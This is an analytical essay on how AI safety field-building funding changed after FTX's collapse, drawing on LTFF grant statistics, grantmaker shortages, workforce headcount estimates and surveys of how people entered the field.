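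Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (2023) describe a typical grant, to Joseph Bloom, in *April 2023*. The fund paid him $50,000 to study the inner workings of a small AI model. According to a reference, he had been among the top three participants in ARENA. The fund manager who evaluated the grant had encouraged Bloom to apply for jobs at safety organizations, because he thought people usually got more done there than alone. But those jobs were so competitive that he expected none of the organizations to hire Bloom. Bloom later received more funding to continue.

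Grants sometimes lead to jobs. The LTFF paid Logan Smith $40,000 every six months for two years, and he and his collaborators published a method for finding interpretable features inside language models. Anthropic published similar work around the same time. Linchuan Zhang, one of the fund's managers, believed that Anthropic later hired some of the independent researchers the fund had paid to do this work. A senior researcher told him that Anthropic's version was much more valuable, so the grants may have been more useful for supporting the researchers than for producing the method.

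A cut at this stage can waste money already spent on training. Suppose a program spends $50,000 on each of ten trainees and five of them stay in the field, so the training cost is $100,000 per researcher. If two of the five then leave because they can't get $37,000 grants, funders save $74,000, but the training cost per remaining researcher rises to $167,000. The loss is smaller if the two would have done poor research, or if they take jobs in industry and come back later.

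### The LTFF's grants before and after April 2023

Zhang, Parikh and colleagues (2024), in *May 2023 to March 2024*, reported on the 11 months after the period that Bergal's team had covered.

| | January 2022–April 2023 | May 2023–March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Grants paid | 327 | 141 |
| Amount paid | $12.16M | $5.36M |
| Grants per month | 20.4 | 12.8 |
| Amount per month | $760,000 | $488,000 |
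| Average grant | $37,200 | $38,000 |
| Applications accepted | 37.4% | 19.3% |

The fund made 37 percent fewer grants per month and gave out 36 percent less money. The average grant hardly changed, so the fund supported fewer people instead of giving each person less. These totals include biosecurity and other work on catastrophic risks, but AI safety made up a large share.

The acceptance rate fell further, by almost half. More applications could lower the acceptance rate, but they wouldn't by themselves explain the fall in the number of grants. Applications also barely rose, from about 74 a month in the first period (69 in 2022 and 90 in early 2023) to 75 a month in the second (825 in total). The big rise had come earlier, from 35 a month in late 2021.

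The fund's figures are not quite consistent, though. If 327 grants were 37.4 percent of applications, the fund received only about 870 applications in the first period, but the monthly averages imply nearly 1,200. The fund also reported receiving 878 applications between March 2022 and March 2023 alone, so the 37.4 percent figure probably leaves out some applications. Dividing the grants paid by all applications gives about 28 percent in the first period and 17 percent in the second. That is still a large fall, almost entirely because the fund made fewer grants.

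The fund's managers thought applications had improved, though the applications may have got worse. Lawrence Chan, a guest manager, wanted to fund between a third and a half of a batch of AI safety applications he reviewed in 2023. The managers were asking for donations at the time, so they had a reason to emphasize the quality of applications. But the fund had clearly become stricter. Its managers score each application from −5 to +5 and approve it if the average is high enough. The required average was 2.0 before November 2022, then 2.5, and 2.9 by August 2023. According to Bergal and colleagues, the first increase alone would have ruled out 28 percent of the fund's earlier 2022 grants.

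The cut was probably deeper in the middle of 2023 than the 11-month average suggests. The fund spent about $1 million a month from March to May. In early July it had $993,000 left and put on hold roughly the bottom 40 percent of the grants that had met its standard. The standard was highest around September and was back to about its early-2023 level by spring 2024.

Even in this leaner period, the fund made more than twice as many grants per month as in the second half of 2021, when it had 34 grantees. But by this time, far more people had finished training and needed a grant to continue.

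### The appeal of August 2023

In August 2023 the LTFF and the EA Infrastructure Fund (EAIF), which supports EA groups and other community projects, asked the public for $4.4 million over six months. Caleb Parikh, who led EA Funds, and Zhang argued for the request in *LTFF and EAIF are unusually funding-constrained right now* (2023).

The shortage came partly from a plan to make the two funds more independent. Open Philanthropy had provided 40 percent of the LTFF's funding in 2022 and 84 percent of the EAIF's. It replaced its fixed grants with a temporary match of $2 for every $1 that others gave, up to $3.5 million per fund. In *EA Funds organisational update*, Parikh said that both organizations had become keener on a separate grantmaker since the Future Fund closed. He hoped the change would make applicants less dependent on one funder and more willing to disagree with that funder. But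 donations from individuals had also been falling, which made it a bad time for the funds to lose their guaranteed income and look for new donors.

| | LTFF | EAIF |
|---|---|---|
| Target spending per month | $1M | $800,000 |
| Expected monthly gap in August | $640,000 | $600,000 |
| Monthly gap on 13 September | $450,000 | $550,000 |
| Match used by 21 December | All $3.5M | $1.3M of $3.5M |

By 13 September, donors had given or firmly promised about $1.1 million to the LTFF and $500,000 to the EAIF, and the match tripled these amounts. Zhang thought neither fund was still very short of money for the next six months, though both could make good use of more. The LTFF's donors later used up the whole match, so they gave at least $1.75 million and the fund received at least $5.25 million. The EAIF, the fund that paid for groups, did much worse.

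Many MATS trainees had applied to the LTFF for grants to continue their research, and they couldn't wait until December for an answer. This was one reason Habryka thought the fund's next $1.3 million would pay for some of the best grants he had seen as a grantmaker. Parikh guessed that $100 in August was as useful to the fund as $140 three months later.

One reader asked why, in that case, the fund didn't pay half of each stipend immediately and the rest when more donations arrived. He would rather support 14 researchers in installments than 10 in advance. Zhang replied that living on a 12-month grant was already hard, that many people with only three months' money would spend much of it looking for another job, and that some would leave for universities or companies. He also doubted that a few months' delay did as much harm as Parikh had guessed. The reader's plan would still have been worth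 trying for people with savings, though they needed the grants least.

Slow decisions caused a similar problem. In a question-and-answer thread that September, Zhang said that half of applicants heard back within about a month but that the average wait was about two. The funding shortage had probably lengthened the wait, because managers were holding good applications while they looked for money or another funder. Someone with fundraising experience thought that two months was faster than 80 percent of charitable foundations. That is a fair defense of the fund, but trainees whose stipends have ended still have to cover their rent while they wait.

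The founder of AI Safety Support, which helped newcomers to the field, said that their experience with EA Funds, as an applicant and through other projects, was a significant part of their decision to close the organization. They didn't say whether the problem was refusals, delays or something else, so the closure can't be attributed to lack of money alone.

Other funders made up some of the difference. In an overview of EA funding in late 2023, Ville and Jona counted five new grantmakers that year. Four of them had together committed $8.5 million to $9.7 million, while the LTFF's cut was about $3.3 million a year. But some of the new money came from existing donors such as Jaan Tallinn, and not all of it was for AI safety. One of the new funders received about 600 applications, and another received about 500.

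### Who fell just below the line

The fund described the kinds of application it would accept at different budgets in the Long-Term Future Fund's *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?* (2023). Its managers ranked six months of real applications, then blended some of them into fictional examples. These are the ones closest to a trainee's situation:

| Raised over six months | Example that the fund could then afford |
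|---|---|
| $1M | Four months for a physics PhD student to move into AI safety, $7,500 |
| $5M | Nine months for a machine learning graduate to work with a senior researcher on safety tests, $75,000 |
| $7.5M | A year in a new research area for a computer science PhD whose earlier training grant had produced little, $85,000 |
| $10M | Six months for a junior software engineer to continue alignment research at a notable institution, $40,000 |

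The bar in August 2023 was somewhere between the first two rows, so the physics student would still have received a grant, but the machine learning graduate might not have. By spring 2024, the graduate would probably have qualified again.

Zhang also described a common kind of borderline applicant, a student or recent graduate of a top university with some interest in the field and above-average ability but nothing exceptional. Some might want 6 to 12 months' pay for a project that excites a mentor but not the fund's managers. Others wanted to take a course in AI safety or read widely before choosing a career. He thought a typical application like this would have narrowly succeeded before November 2022 and narrowly failed afterward.

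So the first people to lose out were those whose promise was hardest to judge. A funding bar should work this way if grantmakers judge applicants well, but grantmakers are also most likely to be wrong about these people. The EAIF had published no similar list at the time, so it is harder to say which student groups or courses fell just below its bar.

### Money that nobody had time to give away

Open Philanthropy had far more money than the LTFF, but in 2023 it was badly short of grantmakers. Ajeya Cotra was the only person there working mainly on grants for technical AI safety research until a second joined her in October. She had spent her first few months dealing with researchers who had lost Future Fund funding. In October she wrote that Open Philanthropy had recommended about $25 million in technical safety grants in 2022 and a similar amount so far in 2023, and that with more staff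 the total could easily double or more.

Open Philanthropy's recruitment and training team had eight people, and its AI governance and biosecurity teams had five each. The recruitment and training team sometimes paid for people to learn new skills, but Cotra had no time to run an open application process for research. MATS graduates with good projects therefore couldn't simply apply to Open Philanthropy when the LTFF was short of money, though Open Philanthropy might still fund some of them through other routes. Asya Bergal, who worked for both funders, estimated that only about 10 percent of the LTFF's stronger applicants also applied to Open Philanthropy's programs.

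Open Philanthropy also could not easily take over the work of the LTFF, a smaller fund. Habryka estimated that the LTFF made about 250 grants a year with the equivalent of 1.5 full-time staff. He thought Open Philanthropy's longtermist community-building team made 350 to 450 a year with seven or eight. By these figures, the LTFF made about 170 grants per person and Open Philanthropy's team about 50. The LTFF managed this partly by relying on part-time managers and volunteers, but one drawback was that it replied slowly.

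Favaloro, who later set up a second technical grantmaking team at Open Philanthropy, agreed that a lack of staff had held back its grants too much. But when his colleagues looked for opportunities they were missing, they were surprised by how few excellent projects were ready to start, which suggests that Open Philanthropy wasn't leaving hundreds of good projects unfunded. A search like that would miss trainees who needed supervision and six months to find a good question, so there may have been a shortage of both grantmakers and finished proposals.

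The shortage of grantmakers outlasted the shortage of funding. In spring 2026, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) expected to direct about $1 billion to AI work that year from Good Ventures alone. Its post *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026) advertised jobs in which a new grantmaker would probably handle more than $30 million in the first year. According to the post, if the organization hired one fewer person, that money would usually sit in an account for another year.

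One reader, who had sometimes made grants for SFF, found this hard to believe. He named five organizations, including MATS, that he thought could each use another $10 million. He also pointed out that SFF gave away millions with temporary staff who worked for a month or two. The post's author replied that some organizations wanted to avoid depending on Coefficient Giving, that others could use more money but not well enough to meet its standard, and that some were waiting for staff to review them. He also expected new staff to spend much of their time designing projects and finding people to lead them, which takes longer than reviewing applications.

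This is bad for individual trainees. A funder with $30 million to spend would have to make nearly 800 grants a year at the LTFF's average of $38,000. At the LTFF's pace of 170 grants a year, it would spend only about $6 million. A funder with plenty of money and few staff will prefer to give a large sum to a program or an employer and let it choose the people. Trainees then benefit only if one of those organizations takes them.

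### Were entrants ever the scarce resource?

One argument is that the cuts to conferences, groups and courses did little harm because the field was short of mentors and jobs. If 300 trained people compete for 50 jobs, all 50 jobs would still be filled if only 250 people competed. On this view, a funder should stop paying to attract more people and spend the money on mentors and jobs instead.

There is decent evidence that opportunities at the later stages were limited. Bergal and colleagues said that MATS had generally had many more qualified applicants than places. In July 2023 the alignment researcher John Wentworth wrote that grantmakers had told him for years that they lacked people and projects to fund, but that in the previous month or two they had begun to lack money instead.

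Mentors and experienced staff were still scarce in 2025. MATS Research interviewed 23 people about hiring in late 2025 and found too few senior researchers to supervise junior ones. It also found that very selective hiring kept promising candidates out. Ryan Kidd, who co-directs MATS, gave a similar account to 80,000 Hours for *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* (2026). He singled out research managers, who need an understanding of the research, management experience and good interpersonal skills. BlueDot's *We asked AI safety orgs about their hiring needs*, based on conversations with more than ten hiring managers, found that the hardest people to recruit were those who could lead work independently and cared deeply about the risks of AI.

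MATS and BlueDot train people for these jobs, so they know the employers well but have an interest in describing a shortage that training can fix. MATS Research called its findings a synthesis of impressions, not a quantitative study, and it did fewer interviews about governance than about technical work. The evidence for a shortage of experienced people is much stronger than the evidence for any estimate of how many newcomers the field could do without.

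Employers of different sizes also wanted different kinds of people. MATS had interviewed people at 31 organizations or research groups for an earlier study, and found that small technical teams mostly wanted "iterators", who are good at running experiments and learning from them quickly. Teams of 10 to 30 people had a greater need for "amplifiers", who can do research but are especially good at managing people and projects. So as an organization grows, it benefits less from additional junior researchers unless it has someone to manage them.

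But today's shortage of senior people doesn't show that recruiting beginners was a mistake, because beginners take years to become senior researchers. If too few people entered the field in 2018, it would be short of mentors in 2025 however many students it had. Similarly, recruiting fewer people in 2023 might not lead to a shortage of senior people until around 2030. The example of 300 people and 50 jobs also leaves out jobs created by entrants who start organizations and hire others, as the AISC alumni who co-founded Apollo did.

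The argument's other weakness is that filling 50 jobs from 250 people gives the same result as filling them from 300 only if none of the missing 50 were among the best. As in the dispute over AISC and MATS, that depends on how well funders can spot ability early. Suppose 1,000 people enter and 20 of them could one day lead a research team. If funders pick the 100 who seem most promising and catch 12 of the 20, cutting the other 900 places, which look wasteful, loses eight potential leaders.

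There is no good estimate of how many such people grantmakers miss, but there are signs that they often misjudge applicants. Habryka strongly disagreed with most of Alex Turner's research directions but still considered the grants to him among the LTFF's best in recent years, because Turner kept finding more than Habryka had expected. The fund had supported him with $30,000 in 2020 and again in 2021 before approving $220,000 for a year's work. One manager strongly favored another application, for a group that maintains AI safety websites, while two others doubted that it met the bar. The fund approved it after a vote. It generally leaned toward making a grant when one manager was very excited and the rest were neutral, which makes sense only if averaging the managers' opinions would miss some of the best people.

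Coefficient Giving's own hiring shows a similar pattern. In the comments on its 2026 post, the author said that general grantmaking jobs often suited people straight out of university, but that the organization had extended the deadline because too few people had applied. A reader noted that the four successful early-career hires the author mentioned had all gone to Harvard or Oxford. A field that recruits from so few universities can easily be short of applicants for one job while turning away hundreds for another.

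The argument about scarce mentors and jobs is probably right about the short run, since fewer students in introductory courses in 2023 can't have left many research jobs empty in 2024. But it is a much stronger case for moving money from recruitment to stipends and mentors than for what happened in 2023, when the LTFF cut its stipends at the same time. Employers also still saw some value in training. In *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For*, Barnes (2025) reported that when 38 leaders of AI safety organizations suggested how candidates could improve their skills, they repeatedly named several training programs.

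Experienced people from other fields could fill some management jobs without first spending years as junior researchers. *New talent is coming to AI safety* drew on interviews with 18 professionals who were seriously trying to switch into the field and seven people who led organizations or worked on recruitment. It concluded that the professionals had answered the field's call for help but were finding it unusually hard to get in. Most of the 18 had come forward after reading an earlier article by the same authors, so the interviews reveal little about how many others were trying to switch.

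## How many people entered the field from 2022 to 2026

The number of people working on AI safety rose while funders were cutting the programs meant to recruit them. Stephen McAleese estimated that the field had about 400 full-time workers in 2022 and 1,100 in September 2025, though a good part of the increase comes from his second count being more thorough.

### Counting the field

McAleese listed every organization he could find, with its founding date and a guess at its number of full-time workers. He found them through Google and an AI research tool, then looked at their staff pages, LinkedIn and published work. His 2022 estimate was 300 people in technical research and 100 in policy, governance and other non-technical work. His 2025 estimate was 600 people in technical research and 500 in non-technical work.

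The 2025 list also allows a fairer comparison, because it gives founding dates. The totals below assume that each organization had its 2025 staff from the year it was founded, and leave out a duplicate entry:

| | Technical | Non-technical | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2022 | 400 | 290 | 690 |
| End of 2023 | 530 | 380 | 910 |
| End of 2024 | 590 | 480 | 1,070 |
| September 2025 | 610 | 490 | 1,100 |

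On this basis the field grew by about 60 percent in three years, compared with 175 percent in McAleese's original figures. The true figure is probably between the two. The table understates growth because it assumes that organizations founded before 2023 never hired anyone afterwards, while the original comparison overstates it because the 2022 count missed many people in policy. The table is also unreliable for individual years, since an organization founded in 2023 may have done most of its hiring in 2025.

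Readers pointed out both undercounts and overcounts. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley said it had about 18 technical staff, where McAleese had listed 10. He also thought the list left out many Chinese groups, and academics who work on safety without calling it that. But someone at a Cambridge research center listed with 25 people guessed that only a quarter of its work was relevant. Another reader noticed that McAleese's revisions always raised the count, and suggested that he was still undercounting by 50 to 100 percent. That would mean 900 to 1,200 technical workers alone.

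The number of researchers who listed AI governance as an interest on Google Scholar also grew, from 45 in McAleese's 2022 count to more than 300 in his 2025 count. Some of them may just have adopted a fashionable label. The companies building AI grew quickly too, with OpenAI going from about 300 employees in 2021 to 3,000 in 2025, so safety workers may not have become a larger share of the people working on AI.

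About two-fifths of the people on the 2025 list worked at organizations founded in 2023 or later. About 135 of them worked for three government bodies: the UK's AI Security Institute, the EU's AI Office and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Governments paid for those jobs, so they could be created even if philanthropists spent little on student groups.

The list has 14 technical organizations founded in 2022, 10 in 2023 and 15 in 2024. A funding shock could have caused the dip in 2023, but so could chance, and new non-technical organizations became more common that year.

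McAleese's September 2025 count is the latest. If the growth rates he fitted to his data continued (about 21 percent a year for technical staff and 30 percent for the rest), the field would have had roughly 1,400 people by September 2026. This is a projection, and his previous one was too low by a fifth.

### What happened to EA

EA as a whole did worse. *How has FTX's collapse impacted EA?* (October 2023) compared public data from before and after the bankruptcy. The EA newsletter went from gaining about 289 subscribers a month to losing 153. New pledges to Giving What We Can, whose members promise to donate part of their income, fell by about 70 percent. The number of people giving through EA Funds had grown every year since 2017, but was about 20 percent lower in September 2023 than a year earlier.

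The study also drew on a December 2022 survey of people in EA about the crisis, run by the research organization Rethink Priorities. About 38 percent said the crisis had made them less likely to associate with EA, and 30 percent had substantially lost trust in its public figures or leaders. Average satisfaction with the community had fallen by between 0.5 and 1 point, to about 7.5 out of 10. Several other controversies followed in early 2023, so a later survey might have found worse results.

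Some of the organizations concerned thought the study was too pessimistic. 80,000 Hours said that in its own data, only some figures had dipped in the first half of 2023, and those had recovered in the third quarter. It had spent very little on marketing in late 2022, and the months before that had been unusually good. The head of Giving What We Can agreed that FTX had done more damage than many people recognized, but said that the board of its parent charity had told it to pause its year-end campaigns during the crisis. CEA later found an error in its newsletter data, and said that subscriber numbers had been flat since mid-2023.

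The figures partly measure how much EA organizations were advertising. Advertising explains the newsletter figures better than the EA Forum figures, because people who already knew about EA also became less active on the Forum. The study's author argued that inflation and falling cryptocurrency prices couldn't explain much, because both had begun well before November 2022. That seems right, but it doesn't show how much of the effect came from disillusionment and how much from the loss of FTX's money.

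Growth estimates also depend on which periods are compared. The study found that the Forum had about as many logged-in users in August 2023 as in August 2022. CEA, using yearly averages, projected a 48 percent rise for 2023. Both can be true if most of the growth came in late 2022, because the 2022 average includes the quieter months before it.

Ben West, CEA's interim head, predicted that the next survey would show opinions moving back toward their earlier level. By 2025 participation had partly recovered, and CEA reported that its programs engaged 25 percent more people that year.

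### Why AI safety could grow without EA

Interest in AI risk, however, was rising. In autumn 2023, CEA projected that Google searches about existential risk from AI would rise 269 percent that year, while searches for effective altruism would fall 21 percent. On LessWrong, the number of well-received posts about AI was on course to double to about 1,100.

Before 2023, many people learned about AI risk from an EA group or a book by an EA philosopher. From 2023, people could read about it in a newspaper, then apply to a government institute or change their PhD topic without meeting anyone from EA. West thought that AI safety's new respectability would attract older and more senior people. A count of AI safety staff would include these people even if they never subscribed to an EA newsletter.

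EA can gain or lose active members without changing the number of people who work on AI safety. Someone who stops reading the EA Forum because of FTX may keep their job at an AI safety organization, and a new EA member may go into animal welfare or global health.

One commenter on *How has FTX's collapse impacted EA?* thought the AI boom made EA's figures look worse. The commenter argued that someone forecasting EA's growth in September 2022 would have expected a very good 2023 if told that public concern about AI was about to soar, so even flat engagement means that something was holding EA back. This matters for AI safety if many of its future staff still come through EA, as many people already in the field in 2023 had.

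### What people said had brought them in

Open Philanthropy surveyed people in the field in 2020 and 2023. The 2020 survey had up to 217 respondents per question, most of them interested in or working on longtermist causes (Rose, *Introduction & Takeaways*). Open Philanthropy invited people its staff and advisers considered especially promising, and asked them what had most increased the good they expected to do.

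When the survey counted direct contact with particular people, such as conversations, as a category, organizations got roughly 40 percent of the credit, personal contact 30 percent, books and other writing 15 percent, and groups and discussion platforms 10 percent. These answers probably understate the influence of the programs that funders cut first, because conferences, offices and retreats exist largely so that people can meet. A respondent who got advice from a researcher at a conference may have credited only the researcher.

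Before the survey, Rose and his colleague Claire Zabel had thought it plausible that a few programs would have over 100 times more impact than the rest. The results were much more even. So losing one typical program probably did limited damage, but funders could not have safely kept only a few programs and dropped all the others.

The 2023 survey is more useful for judging the cuts. Asya Bergal, in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, gives the answers of 329 people who were working on global catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. Without any prompting, they named the four biggest influences on their careers:

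| Influence | People who named it | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A university group | 82 | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | 66 | 20% |
| EA Global or EAGx | 38 | 12% |
| Lightcone, including LessWrong | 15 | 5% |
| SERI MATS | 6 | 2% |
| Atlas Fellowship | 6 | 2% |
| AI Safety Fundamentals, online | 5 | 2% |

About 60 percent of respondents named at least one program or organization that Open Philanthropy was funding. Many also named things that cuts to grants could not remove, such as Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing on AI and rationality (11 percent).

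Of the programs that lost funding in 2023, conferences clearly had the strongest record. University groups did better still, but Open Philanthropy kept paying their organizers that year. The cuts therefore look less harmful than they might have been, since funders mostly protected university groups, the most-cited route into the field, and ran conferences, the next most-cited in-person route, for less money.

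Lightcone's closed office barely shows up in the survey of how people got into the field. Of the 15 people who named Lightcone, 12 specifically named LessWrong, which stayed open. But the survey is a poor test of how much the office helped, because an office mostly helps people who already have a reason to be there.

Atlas did better than its position in the table suggests. It had taught only about 110 students, all since 2022, whereas thousands of people had been to an EA Global. If all six people who named Atlas were former students, about one student in 18 was already in the survey and considered Atlas a major influence. Some of the six may have been staff, though, since running a program can also lead people into the field. One of the people whose career Asya Bergal describes was teaching at Atlas when he met the colleague who later brought him to 80,000 Hours to make videos.

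AI Safety Camp isn't on the published list, whose lowest entries had five mentions each. Open Philanthropy didn't fund the camp, and if it chose respondents as it had in 2020, it invited mostly people its staff and advisers knew. The camp's alumni may therefore have been less likely to be invited.

The main weakness of both surveys is that a funder asked people it considered promising about programs it was paying for. The surveys left out nearly everyone who had started toward the field and given up, including people whom a program had put off. The 2020 survey also mostly covered influences from 2015 to 2018. The 2023 survey came too early to show much about the cuts, because respondents were describing what had already influenced them.

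More than one program can also count the same person. Apollo's founder, Marius Hobbhahn, was given a book about superintelligent AI in his first week at university in 2015. He got a grant from the LTFF in 2022, joined MATS in early 2023, and then started Apollo. He had also attended AISC, and supporters cited him among its successful alumni when the camp was short of money. The book, the grant, MATS and AISC may all have helped him, but adding up the people each one helped would count him four times.

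### Why the headcount can't settle it

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, 19 days after FTX filed for bankruptcy. In March 2023 an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems, and in May the heads of the leading AI companies signed a statement that AI could cause human extinction. Funding for recruitment fell while far more people became interested without being recruited, so a simple comparison of 2022 with later years can't separate the effects of these two changes.

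The delay between a program and a job makes this harder. Hobbhahn took about eight years to get from the book to Apollo. Ryan Kidd, now co-director of MATS, took about two years to get from rediscovering AI risk to helping run the program. A student who would have joined a group in 2023 might therefore have started work in 2025, or might not start until 2031. Most of the people in McAleese's 2025 count had probably taken their first steps toward the field before the cuts.

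McAleese found that the count rose every year, which shows only that new interest and new employers outweighed whatever was lost. The cuts could still have slowed growth. If the field would have reached 1,200 people without them, they reduced it by 100 workers, even though the count kept rising. If the count had fallen, the cuts would have been an obvious possible cause, since interest was rising so fast. A flat count would have suggested that something was stopping interested people from becoming workers, but that could have been a shortage of either jobs or training.

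Comparing similar people would be more informative. The LTFF scores its applications, so it could check how many applicants who narrowly passed in 2023, and how many who narrowly failed, now work on AI safety. Both groups would have heard the same news about ChatGPT, and the fund's managers would have rated them about equally promising. If the successful applicants were much more likely to be in the field, the grants were probably the reason. Comparing cities that lost a paid EA organizer with cities that kept one would provide weaker evidence, because funders chose the cities partly on merit.

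### What AISC's frozen money might have cost

AISC is one of the few programs for which the number of researchers lost can be estimated. At Arb Research's estimate of $12,000 to $30,000 per new researcher, the $255,000 that AISC froze after FTX's collapse would have paid for about 8 to 21 people. Even 21 would be 2 percent of the 2025 headcount, though AISC was one small program among many.

The estimated loss of 8 to 21 people is weak because it uses an average cost, and the frozen money would have gone mostly to organizers' salaries. When the salaries stopped, the organizers worked unpaid and took 159 participants in the camp's ninth edition, up from 66 in the eighth. At the 5 to 10 percent rate in Arb's research, which the estimate also relies on, the ninth edition would have produced 8 to 16 new researchers, compared with 3 to 7 from the eighth.

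A better method is to estimate what the salaries would have added. Paid staff might have kept in touch with teams and rescued projects that were going badly. If that had raised the share of the ninth edition's participants who became researchers from 5 percent to 10 percent, the freeze meant about eight fewer researchers. If paid staff would have made no difference, the freeze didn't reduce the number that year, although it was hard on the organizers. Nobody knows which is closer to the truth. AISC later found enough money for back pay and a paid tenth edition, so the funding may not have been lost for good.

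Arb's conversion rate is also based partly on participants' own opinions, and it combines camps that differed in format and selection. Holton, the main evaluator, thought it would be interesting to repeat the analysis on the eighth edition, which was large enough to study on its own.

A count of researchers is also a poor guide to what they would have achieved. A reader of Holton and Yagudin's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp (Arb Research)* pointed out that a "marginal" project is barely worth funding, but a new researcher might go on to do far better work than that. Losing eight researchers could therefore matter a lot or hardly at all.

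### Who was lost

McAleese counted jobs at organizations, so his figures can't show where the workers came from or whether they could afford to train. The evidence about who would have entered the field but didn't is mostly indirect.

People who lived far from Berkeley or London probably had more trouble entering the field. Asya Bergal tells the stories of eight people she thinks are doing important work, and at least five of them went to the San Francisco Bay Area for a workshop, retreat or training program along the way. One was Kidd, who was doing a physics PhD in Queensland, Australia. He took an online course, failed to get into two research institutes, joined the MATS pilot, and met many of his future colleagues at a retreat in Berkeley. In 2023, someone like him could still have taken the course, but would have found it harder to get to the retreat because funders were paying for fewer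 flights and retreats.

EAGxBerlin, a regional conference, had a smaller budget in 2023 and limited its size. Attendance fell considerably, so people in Germany lost places at a local event. EAGxAustralia had 290 attendees, six more than in 2022, so people in Australia mainly lost help with travel to distant events.

The field was already drawing heavily on a few universities. In the 2020 survey, respondents gave the groups at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard 40 to 55 percent of all the credit they gave to EA groups of any kind. These universities may have unusually able students and good groups, or Open Philanthropy's advisers may have known more of the universities' graduates. A funder that uses these results to decide which groups to support may keep missing people at universities where it has never looked.

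A lack of savings probably also kept people out of the field. Four of the eight people in Asya Bergal's stories took time off from their studies to work on or learn about AI safety. One student expected to spend three days in the Bay Area, was offered teaching work at a bootcamp, and stayed for six weeks. Someone with rent to pay or a child at home would have found that much harder. Training programs that dropped or rationed their stipends after 2022 made such people choose between an income and a chance to enter the field.

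*Analysis of AI Safety Surveys for Field-Building Insights* found, to its author's surprise, that academics were less concerned about funding than people in industry, possibly because an academic can often change research topic and keep the same salary, while an engineer may have to resign. In the comments on Asya Bergal's post, a reader proposed insurance for people who leave a job to start a recruiting or training project. If the project failed and they couldn't find decent work, a funder would pay them $2,000 to $5,000 a month for up to five years. The reader expected most of them to find jobs quickly, so the insurance might cost very little.

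The 2023 figures for newcomers show weaker interest in EA and tougher competition for places. CEA expected about 1,155 people to take its introductory online course that year, down from 1,402 in 2022, even though people can take such a course without a local group or money for travel. Atlas expected 4,730 high-quality applications for about 100 places, compared with 2,475 for 111 places the year before. That was about 47 strong applicants per place, up from about 22. The program closed that November.
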